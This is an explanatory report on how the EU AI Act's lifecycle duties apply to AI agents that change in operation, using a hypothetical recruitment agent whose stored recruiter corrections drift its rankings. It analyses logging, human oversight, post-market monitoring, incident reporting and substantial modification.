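# Lifecycle oversight of AI systems, and why it is hard to apply to agents that change in operation

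## What lifecycle oversight is, and what it assumes about software

Lifecycle oversight of an AI system is the set of checks that regulators, standards bodies and companies apply to it from first design to withdrawal from use. Some checks are legal duties, as under the European Union's AI Act, and others come from technical standards or a company's own rules. For most checks, someone examines a particular version of the system, decides whether it is acceptable and records what it does, and later someone compares the system in use with that record. The *assessed baseline* is everything the approval covered, meaning the version, its behaviour and its documentation.

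The comparison suits software that stays the same until its maker issues a new version, but it suits AI agents less well. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and acting on outside systems, with little human involvement in between. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, EU law has no separate category for agents and covers them as AI systems. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

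An agent that screens job applications might read CVs, query a database of candidates, schedule interviews and store recruiters' corrections to its rankings. The company that develops the agent, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name is the *provider*. The employer that uses it to fill vacancies is the *deployer*. Often a different company trained the language model inside the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and the agent as separate objects of regulation, with different duties for the firms that supply them. It also places recruitment agents among the *high-risk AI systems*, which the AI Act subjects to its strictest product requirements because of their intended use.

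### The stages and the checks that belong to them

ISO/IEC 5338, the international standard on AI life cycles, dates from 2023. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). The standard covers a system from inception to retirement but does not prescribe a single sequence, and stages can repeat or overlap. Other schemes are coarser, such as the Australian government's *AI system lifecycle*, which has only three stages: discover, operate and retire. Dividing the life cycle into design, testing, release, operation, change and retirement gives enough detail to show where each kind of oversight belongs.

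At the design stage, the provider states the system's *intended purpose*, meaning its use, context and conditions, and turns it into measurable requirements. ISO/IEC 5338 gives the example of a model that tells a cat from a dog in 90% of cases, on daylight photographs showing the whole animal. The requirements also set how much the system may do alone and which decisions stay with a person. Oversight at this stage consists mostly of reading documents. For the recruitment agent, a reviewer would check whether it may reject applicants or only rank them, and whether the provider's risk analysis addresses discrimination.

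Testing covers both verification, which checks the system against its written requirements, and validation, which checks whether it does the job people need in the place where they will use it. A tester can learn little about a machine-learning model by reading its code, because the model's behaviour depends on numerical parameters set during training. Testers therefore measure the model statistically, on examples kept out of its training. Agents need further tests because they take actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends testing the whole workflow, including whether the agent calls the right tools with the right permissions in the right order, and repeating the tests because results vary. No test set covers everything an agent might do, so whoever approves an agent relies on tests of only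 a sample of its possible behaviour. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats exhaustive testing as generally infeasible and instead selects scenarios by risk: typical cases, boundary cases, foreseeable misuse, and rare failures with serious consequences.

A *release* is a version of software that the provider fixes, identifies and issues as a unit. Formal approval usually happens at this point, because there is now a definite version to approve. Release can happen in stages. When Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced two coding agents in October 2025, it gave them first to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems and without access to add-on tool servers, and built central logging before widening their use.

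Once the system is in operation, oversight becomes monitoring. Engineers look for *data drift*, where the inputs stop resembling the training data (for example, when applicants begin to write their CVs with AI), and for *concept drift*, where the right answer changes, as when an employer drops its degree requirement. ISO/IEC 5338 extends this monitoring to systems that do not learn in use, because the world around them can still change. For agents, there is little research on this stage. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that testing accounted for the largest share of the contributions, while evidence from sustained operation was much scarcer than evidence from controlled evaluations.

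When a system changes, somebody has to record what differs, decide which tests to repeat and approve the result. IMDA suggests sorting changes by risk: a light review for small edits to the agent's instructions, a full governance review for a new model or a change in autonomy, and an immediate fresh risk assessment where the change affects high-stakes decisions. If a new model performs badly, engineers can roll back to the previous one. For systems that learn, ISO/IEC 5338 also lists the option of updating the documentation to reflect the learned behaviour, provided that behaviour still meets the requirements and the contract. This reverses the usual order, in which the documentation comes first and the system has to match it.

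Retiring an AI system is less simple than it sounds because the system leaves data behind. The deployer of the recruitment agent would have to delete applicants' personal details from the agent's memory and logs while keeping any records the law requires, perhaps because a rejected applicant could still bring a complaint.

### How released software keeps its identity

All these checks depend on people being able to tell which system they are talking about, and with ordinary software they usually can. Developers write source code, and a *build* turns it into files that a computer can run. The files do not change by themselves. Each released build has a version number, and a change log lists what differs between versions. Under SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a widely used convention, the number has the form X.Y.Z, for major, minor and patch versions, and 1.10.0 follows 1.9.0. Developers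 must not modify the contents of a version after its release, and any change needs a new number.

A version number is only a label, though, and somebody could attach it to the wrong file. A *cryptographic hash* avoids this problem because it is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation derives from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different result. An assessor can record the fingerprint on the day of approval, and an inspector can recompute it two years later from the installed copy. If the two match, the inspector is looking at the file that the assessor approved.

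Because the build is fixed, anyone can also rerun the original tests on it, and a conventional program should give the same results if the inputs and settings are the same. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026), an essay from a Chinese investment firm, formally describes traditional software as a combination of computing resources, an environment in which it runs, and decision rules that people wrote before the program received any input. Because the same file contains the same rules, the old test results and the approval based on them still hold.

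This reasoning had weak points long before AI. A payroll program pays out different amounts after someone edits a tax table, even though the build has not changed. A fraud filter that consults a list of suspect accounts behaves differently when the list grows. Cloud services weakened the reasoning further. Customers who installed software held a copy and could put off updates. A cloud vendor runs the software on its own machines and can change it several times a day, sometimes for only a fraction of users, and customers may never see a version number.

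Engineers responded by extending their old habits. They now put settings under version control, keep snapshots of data and log every deployment. ISO/IEC 5338 applies this approach to machine learning and suggests that organisations keep each model together with the data used to train it, so that an auditor can trace and repeat the work. The same clause acknowledges that version management no longer gives a clear picture of an AI system's status, because the version numbers of its components do not reflect how it behaves in operation. It adds that several copies of one configuration can behave differently. The standard dates from 2023 and describes AI systems in general, but the problem is much more pressing for agents with a memory.

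### What an agent is made of

A large language model is a program, trained on a lot of text, that produces text in response to text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that the model cannot act. When an agent books an interview, the model outputs a request for a particular tool, with details such as a name and a time. A surrounding program, which holds the passwords and connections, then carries out the request and can send the result back to the model.

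The model also retains nothing between calls. *Phronix* (2026) describes it as "stateless and stochastic". It samples each answer afresh, and any continuity comes from what the surrounding program, called the *harness*, puts back into the prompt. At each step, the harness selects the instructions and memories that fit in the limited prompt, presents the available tools, executes the call the model returns, enforces permissions, and appends the result before starting again.

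In the recruitment agent, the loop might run as follows. When an application arrives, the harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the job description and any stored corrections relevant to the vacancy. The model requests the CV and a database search for earlier applications by the same person, in that order, then outputs a score with reasons. If the recruiter agrees, the model requests a calendar slot. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and the next application may produce a different one. Cao contrasts agents with traditional software on this point, since an agent's decision logic forms while it runs.

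| Part | What it is | In the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that produces each next step | A model that another company hosts and the provider rents |
| Instructions | Standing text that sets the agent's role and limits | "Rank candidates against the job requirements only" |
| Tools | Functions for reading from other systems and acting on them | CV reader, candidate database, interview calendar |
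| Memory | Information from earlier work that the harness can put back into the prompt | Recruiters' corrections and notes on past vacancies |
| Permissions | Limits on what the agent may see, use or change | Read access to the database, write access to the calendar |

An agent's *running configuration* is the state of its model version, instructions, tools, memory and permissions at a given moment. It is the closest thing an agent has to a build, but no single file contains it. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), even minor edits to a prompt can change what an agent does. The paper therefore proposes a reliability assessment before each such change goes live.

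A *runtime control* is a mechanism that checks, limits, records or stops an agent's actions while it operates, such as a cap on the number of tool calls or a check on each message before it is sent. Where the risk is high, IMDA prefers controls built into the system to instructions in the prompt. For example, if the recruitment agent's database account is read-only, the agent cannot delete a candidate's record whatever text the model produces, whereas an instruction not to delete records works only as long as the model follows it.

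Companies already sell agents much like this one. LinkedIn launched its Hiring Assistant in late 2024, and Fortune's *No one can clearly define an AI agent* (2025) reported that it was intended to adapt to each recruiter's feedback and preferences. LinkedIn has since built a memory layer that retains and reuses knowledge across sessions, which InfoQ's *Designing Memory for AI Agents* (2026) describes as a remedy for the statelessness of language models. Researchers have begun to measure how much such assistants pick up. In *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026), a test on the fifteenth day checks whether the assistant can work out which requirement a recruiter relaxed after a candidate turned down an approach.

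Memory of this sort complicates human oversight because a safeguard can also change the system it is applied to. X0PA, a recruitment software company whose agents IMDA presents as a case study, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection and lets them override the agent's recommendations. Their feedback can then refine the system over time.

Lifecycle oversight is difficult because an agent can change between releases. Suppose an assessor approves version 2.3 of the recruitment agent. Over six months, recruiters repeatedly tell it that people with gaps in their employment have not worked out. The agent stores these corrections, the harness puts them into later prompts, and applicants who took time off to raise children start to rank lower. The version number is still 2.3, the hash of the program still matches, and the change log has no new entry. If an inspector reruns the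 original tests on a clean copy, the agent passes because the copy has none of the stored corrections. Monitoring could reveal the problem, but only if someone measures outcomes for that group of applicants and can tell *behavioural drift*, a lasting change in what the agent does, from ordinary variation between runs. Models, tools and permissions also change after release, as *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out, and some of those changes originate outside both the provider and the deployer. Yet according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act relies largely on reporting that takes place before a system reaches the market, and therefore before any of these changes occur.

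## What the EU AI Act requires from design to withdrawal

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider before the first sale, but several continue while the system is in use. These could in principle reveal when an agent changes in operation. Whether they do depends on what each duty requires someone to record, and whether that record describes a fixed version of the system or the system as it operates.

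### How an agent comes under the Act

The European Commission takes the view that the Act covers agents under its existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model. A typical agent counts as a system because it combines such a model with some form of interface. The definition of a system also mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", which Nannini and colleagues take to include accumulating memory. An agent that learns from its users is therefore well within the Act, though the definition does not settle how the individual duties apply to it.

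Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as its example for employment. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their CVs amounts to profiling.

A provider cannot easily avoid the high-risk requirements by selling a general office assistant. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for all kinds of work, unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's sales examples include ranking job candidates. An employer can also become a provider in law by taking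 an assistant sold for other purposes and setting it to screen applicants.

The table lists some of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The Commission publishes an online edition of the Act with a page for each article.

| Duty | Record it produces | Who holds the record | What the record describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Risks, countermeasures and test results | Provider | A tested version, with reviews during operation |
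| Technical documentation (Art. 11, Annex IV) | Technical file | Provider, for ten years | A version, with updates |
| Logging (Art. 12) | Event logs | Whoever controls them, for at least six months | Operation |
| Information for deployers (Art. 13) | Instructions for use | Provider and deployer | A version |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Description of the oversight measures | Provider and deployer | Measures chosen for a version and used in operation |
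| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Test results and declared accuracy | Provider; the deployer receives the declared figures | A version, though performance must stay consistent |
| Quality management (Art. 17) | Written policies and procedures | Provider, for ten years | The provider's organisation |
| Conformity assessment (Art. 43) | EU declaration of conformity | Provider, for ten years | A version |
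| Deployer duties (Art. 26) | Logs, notices to applicants, reports to the provider | Deployer | Operation |
| Post-market monitoring (Art. 72) | Monitoring plan and performance data | Provider | Operation |
| Serious incidents (Art. 73) | Incident report | Provider and authority | Operation |

### Before the agent goes on sale

Risk management starts from the intended purpose and from *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside that purpose that the provider could expect. The definition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, takes measures against them, and tests the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. For the recruitment agent, one threshold might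 limit the gap in shortlisting rates between equally qualified men and women. One foreseeable misuse would be for a recruiter to stop reading applications and accept every ranking.

Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process over the system's whole life cycle, and the provider must feed monitoring data back into it. Testing must take place before the system goes on the market, but the Act sets no date for repeating it.

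The results go into the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this to include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, its architecture, any third-party models or tools, the oversight measures, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and describe relevant changes, but Annex IV refers here to changes made by the provider. It is not clear that a correction that a recruiter types in and the agent stores would count.

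The logging requirement covers the agent's daily work most directly. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people monitor the system and identify situations that may create a risk or lead to a *substantial modification*. This is an unplanned change after supply that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of the recruitment agent decides which events to log. If the provider logs every ranking and interview but not the entries added to the agent's memory, an inspector could see that scores for applicants with career breaks had fallen but could not find out why.

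The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for this purpose. If recruiters' corrections gradually shift the agent's rankings over eight months, the employer may have lawfully deleted the log entries from when the shift began.

Article 13 requires the provider to give the employer instructions for use that include the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured, known limitations, the oversight measures, the expected lifetime and any maintenance the system needs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include performance figures for particular groups of people. All these figures come from the copy the provider tested, so an employer whose agent has accumulated six months of corrections still has the original figures.

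Human oversight is the one design requirement that explicitly concerns the period of use. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it operates, with the aim of preventing or minimising the risks that remain after the other measures. The oversight has to be in proportion to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, but it must make these choices before the system goes on the market. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

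- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

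These abilities suit a system that produces recommendations, because a recruiter who sees a score with reasons can disagree with it before anything happens. Actions are harder to oversee. Nobody can reverse an interview invitation that the applicant has already read, and if the system is stopped after three of five bookings, someone has to work out which candidates have heard from the company. Anomalies are also difficult to detect for a recruiter who looks at one application at a time, since a gradual change in rankings only becomes visible across hundreds of applications.

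Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. It prescribes a procedure only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The Act's introductory text goes a little further towards runtime controls. According to Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, oversight measures should, where appropriate, ensure that a system has built-in constraints it cannot override. A read-only database account for the recruitment agent would be a simple example. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

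There is still no settled way for an assessor to check oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. With a checklist, an assessor could confirm that the recruitment agent has a stop button. In an experiment, the provider might plant faulty rankings and count how many the recruiters notice. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, which is a good reason to use an experiment, but the Act prescribes neither method.

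Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the life cycle. Providers of systems that continue to learn after going on the market must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The recruitment agent could easily develop such a loop. If it ranks people with career breaks lower, recruiters meet fewer of them, the few who get through look like exceptions, and the next corrections reinforce the pattern. The Act does not limit learning to changes in a model's parameters, and the effect on applicants is the same without such changes, though a provider might argue that an agent with fixed parameters does not "learn".

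The provider must protect the system against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, for instance by poisoning its data. This would include an applicant who hides instructions to the agent in a CV. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a system that meets that law's cybersecurity requirements also satisfies those of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

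Article 17 requires a quality management system, which concerns the company more than the product. The provider must document who is accountable and how it designs and tests systems, manages modifications, reports incidents and keeps records. For the recruitment agent, these procedures would determine who may edit the standing instructions and what happens when the company hosting the model announces a new version. The effort can be proportionate to the provider's size.

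Before supplying a recruitment system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to check that the system meets the legal requirements. The provider verifies its own quality management, examines the technical documentation, and checks that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. The recruitment agent acquires its assessed baseline at this point. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

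Outside assessors, called *notified bodies*, mainly assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes for the kinds of AI that each notified body is competent to assess, and one code, for emerging technologies, includes "Agentic AI". The code does not affect the recruitment agent, because the agent's provider does not need a notified body.

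### While the employer uses it

Once the agent is in use, Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must tell applicants that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. It must also monitor the agent based on the instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to believe that the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the authorities. An employer that monitors only what the instructions mention may never compare results for applicants with and without career breaks.

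One of the employer's duties may apply directly to the agent's memory. Deployers must ensure that the *input data* they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The Act defines input data as data that the system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. A stored correction fits this definition because the harness adds it to later prompts. On this reading, an employer whose recruiters supplied one-sided corrections could be in breach even though the provider's program never changed. This is an inference from the definition, and an employer might reply that the memory is part of the system it bought.

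The provider's own duty during operation is *post-market monitoring*, the planned collection and review of data on how a supplied system performs. Under Article 72, the provider must do this actively and systematically throughout the system's lifetime, using data from deployers or other sources, and must evaluate whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider writes it before the first sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template, which will be voluntary.

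Article 72 requires the provider to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, so showing that the hash of version 2.3 still matches is not enough. But in practice, the provider will judge this with the metrics and thresholds from its original risk analysis. If nobody thought of career breaks at the design stage, the monitoring plan probably has no measure for them. Averages can also mislead when the agent keeps a separate memory for each customer. With 200 employers, the provider has one version but 200 running configurations, and average shortlisting rates may look normal while one employer's agent has drifted badly.

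Article 73 requires the provider to report any *serious incident* to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination against applicants could count as such a breach. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the first aim of the reporting duty is to create an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns.

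The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents in general, including breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
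| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A *widespread infringement* is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A recruitment agent that discriminated across Europe might therefore fall under the two-day limit. The first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

These deadlines depend on somebody becoming aware of an incident at a specific moment, as happens with a factory accident. With the recruitment agent, each ranking might look fine on its own, and the breach might emerge only when an analyst compares six months of outcomes. The 15 days would presumably start with that analysis, long after the first applicants lost their chance of an interview.

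After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay and must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deleting the harmful corrections, the obvious repair for the recruitment agent, would destroy the best evidence of what happened. Leaving the agent running would also affect the evidence, because new corrections would keep changing its memory. The provider would have to copy the whole running configuration first, a step the Act does not mention.

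Under Article 20, a provider whose system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. In the Act, *withdrawal* means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching more customers, while *recall* covers taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. The Act has no separate procedure for ordinary retirement. The provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management records and the declaration of conformity available for ten years after the system went on the market. These records need not include the agent's memory, so ten years later an investigator could find out exactly what the provider assessed but perhaps not how the agent had changed by the time it was retired.

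### What the draft standards cover

The Act's requirements are general, so providers need technical standards to turn them into tests and procedures. Once the EU has cited a *harmonised standard* in its Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards for the Act. Drafts carry the prefix "prEN", and Nannini and colleagues worked from the January 2026 versions.

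The draft prEN 18286 covers quality management under Article 17. It was the first to complete its public enquiry, so outsiders can read its clauses. prEN 18228 covers risk management under Article 9 and requires the provider to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is when identifying its risks. For the recruitment agent, this should at least lead the provider to list the memory as a source of risk. The first part of prEN 18229 covers logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14, and prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity under Article 15. ISO/IEC 24970 is a supporting international standard on AI system logging. Further drafts address accuracy and robustness, data quality and bias.

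Most of these texts were still confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote, so they partly deduced from the Act what the standards will require of agents. They argue, for example, that a cybersecurity standard for systems that call tools must address where to place limits on permissions, and they favour placing them outside the language model. But they also quote a more pessimistic report, in which The Future Society, a think tank, writes that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

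The drafts are late, and CEN and CENELEC aimed to complete them in the last quarter of 2026. Meanwhile, providers can use national guidance. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, has published the *Records guide* on Article 12 and the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

### The duties on the model inside the agent

The company that trained the recruitment agent's language model has its own duties under a different chapter of the Act. A provider of a general-purpose model must normally document it and give the companies that build on it the information they need. Providers of models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these two duties unless the models carry *systemic risk*. This category covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and others that the European Commission designates. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy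 and use of tools can count towards designation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The draft guidance on Article 73 does not address this separate reporting duty, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet their obligations under the Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, a signatory adopts a general framework for managing systemic risk and gives a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The framework must allocate responsibilities within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026)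 identifies four: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

A signatory must update the model report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include a serious incident, a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems, and a material change in the model's capabilities through further training or access to new tools. New evidence that the original evaluations were inaccurate can also require an update. If the signatory plans to change the model itself, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months. These rules provide for change much better than the technical documentation requirements for high-risk systems do.

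These obligations apply to the model because the same model may serve a bank, a hospital and thousands of other customers. Its provider can test for dangerous capabilities that the model would carry into all of those uses. The provider does not know the recruitment agent's instructions or the contents of its memory, and discrimination by one employer's agent is not normally a systemic risk. When recruiters' corrections change the agent's rankings, the model does not change, so its provider has nothing to update.

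Suppose instead that the model's provider improves the model, updates its report and sends the report to the AI Office. The recruitment agent may now behave differently, but the Code does not require the model's provider to send the full report to the agent's provider. The agent's provider depends on its contract and on the documentation for companies that build on the model. The Omnibus strengthened the contract by requiring the supplier of a model, tool or service in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. A breach can lead to a fine. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not.

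The split between model and agent also affects who supervises them. If the same company or corporate group develops both the model and a recruitment agent based on it, the Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of the agent's provider, who then reports serious incidents to that office. An employer outside the group remains under its national authority. The agent in the running example uses another company's model, so a national authority supervises its provider too, unless the agent is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

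### When the duties apply

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The text adopted by the European Parliament and Council postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has merely bought itself time. Raposo counts seventeen extra months for the Annex III systems, but the delay is sixteen.

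The postponement covers Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 26 in the table, but not Article 43, which is in a later section of the same chapter, or Articles 72 and 73, which are in another chapter. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for *Article 73*, while its page on *Article 12* has the new dates. However, Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is itself postponed, so on the most natural reading the recruitment agent's provider has no incidents to report under Article 73 before December 2027. Rules that do not depend on high-risk status, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since August 2026.

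Older systems benefit from a further exception. If the recruitment agent is lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus explains that further units of the same type and model also qualify for the exception, as long as the design stays unchanged. For an agent with a memory, the exception therefore depends heavily on what counts as "design". Replacing the language model might well count as a significant change, while two years of stored corrections might not, even if they had altered more of the agent's decisions.

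## When a change legally creates a new system

Under the Act, a high-risk system that has already passed a conformity assessment legally becomes a new system if it is substantially modified. It then needs a new assessment, even if it keeps its name, version number and customers. This test differs from the one for older systems. The Digital Omnibus replaced other paragraphs in the same articles but did not change the test or the duty to reassess, as its text on EUR-Lex shows.

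### The parts of the test

On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the definition of a substantial modification combines four conditions:

- there is a change to the AI system;
- it happens after the provider has put the system on the market or into service;
- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment;
- it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

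The relevant requirements are in Articles 8 to 15, which range from risk management to cybersecurity. Quality management and the deployer's duties are in a separate part of the chapter. The provider of the recruitment agent does not modify the system by replacing its compliance manager, but it probably does if it removes the button that lets recruiters override a ranking, because human oversight is one of the listed requirements.

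Because only unforeseen changes count, the result depends on the provider's paperwork. Suppose two companies sell almost identical recruitment agents and both replace the language model in March. One described the replacement in its conformity assessment, along with the tests the new model would have to pass, and the other did not mention it. Only the second company can have made a substantial modification, although applicants may notice no difference between the two agents.

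The definition is less clear about what it means for a change to affect compliance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, points out that the definition covers changes for better or worse, so a modification could even take a system out of the high-risk category. On a literal reading, an update that makes the rankings more accurate also affects compliance. It seems more sensible to ask whether the system might now fall short of a requirement, but the definition does not contain that limit. The Act's introductory text, as given on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, is broader in another way. It refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, and its examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture. Under that wording, a provider would have to reassess the system whenever it was unsure about compliance, whereas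 under the definition it could wait until it knew that compliance had suffered.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a substantially modified system to be reassessed, whether the provider intends to sell it to others or the present customer keeps using it. The recruitment agent's provider carries out its own assessments, so it also decides whether a change is substantial.

### The exception for systems that keep learning

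Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they are supplied. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under the recital, the provider must also have assessed the changes at that time.

It also describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent that stores corrections and ranks differently as a result well. A provider might deny that its agent learns to escape the Article 15 duty on feedback loops, but it could then hardly claim an exception reserved for systems that learn.

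The exception covers changes to the system *and its performance*. A sentence such as "the agent learns from recruiters' feedback" is therefore unlikely to be enough, because it describes how the agent changes but not the result. A more useful description would list the ranking criteria that corrections may influence, limit how far shortlisting rates may move for any group, and explain how the provider will check. CERRE likewise reads the exception as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment. Medical-device regulators approve comparable documents, called *predetermined change control plans*.

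The definition already excludes every change that the provider foresaw or planned, so it is unclear what this paragraph adds. It may only be a clarification, or it may set a higher standard for learning systems, under which a provider cannot rely on having vaguely expected the system to change. The second reading gives the paragraph an effect of its own and fits the recital's emphasis on prior assessment.

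### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can take on the provider's obligations, according to the legal newsletter datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. This happens if the party puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

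If an employer substantially modifies the recruitment agent, the original company ceases to be the provider of "that specific AI system", though it remains the provider of the copies it sold to others. Under the Omnibus, the original company must give the employer enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. Breaching these duties can now lead to a fine. The duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception could help a company that sells a general office assistant, but it does not help the recruitment agent's provider, because the agent was high-risk from the start.

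CERRE notes that the Act does not seem to require whoever modifies a system to tell the original provider. The original provider could therefore keep sending updates to a system it is no longer responsible for, and the new provider would have to evaluate each update as a further change.

With stored corrections, it is hard to tell who made the change, and Article 25 does not settle the question. The recruiters typed the corrections, but the provider built the memory and invited recruiters to use it. If the provider assessed this kind of learning in advance, there is no modification and the question does not arise. If it did not, the employer can argue that it only used the product as instructed, while the provider can argue that it never saw the corrections. The employer seems to have the better case, because an ordinary user of a built-in feature would not expect to become a manufacturer.

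### Where the test comes from

The AI Act borrowed the idea from EU product law, which sets out when a repaired or altered product becomes a new one. According to CERRE, the Commission's 2022 *Blue Guide*, a non-binding manual on product rules, sets three conditions: someone has altered the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and someone supplies the altered product or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service. The *Blue Guide* has a parallel three-condition test for software, and it treats software updates and repairs as maintenance as long as they do not affect compliance.

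All three conditions must hold, which makes the Blue Guide's test narrower than the AI Act's in two ways. It requires a new or greater risk, while the AI Act requires only an effect on compliance or a different purpose. It also requires a fresh supply or putting into service, while Article 43 expressly covers a system that stays with the same customer. The second difference matters for agents because a recruitment agent that learns on an employer's premises is never supplied again.

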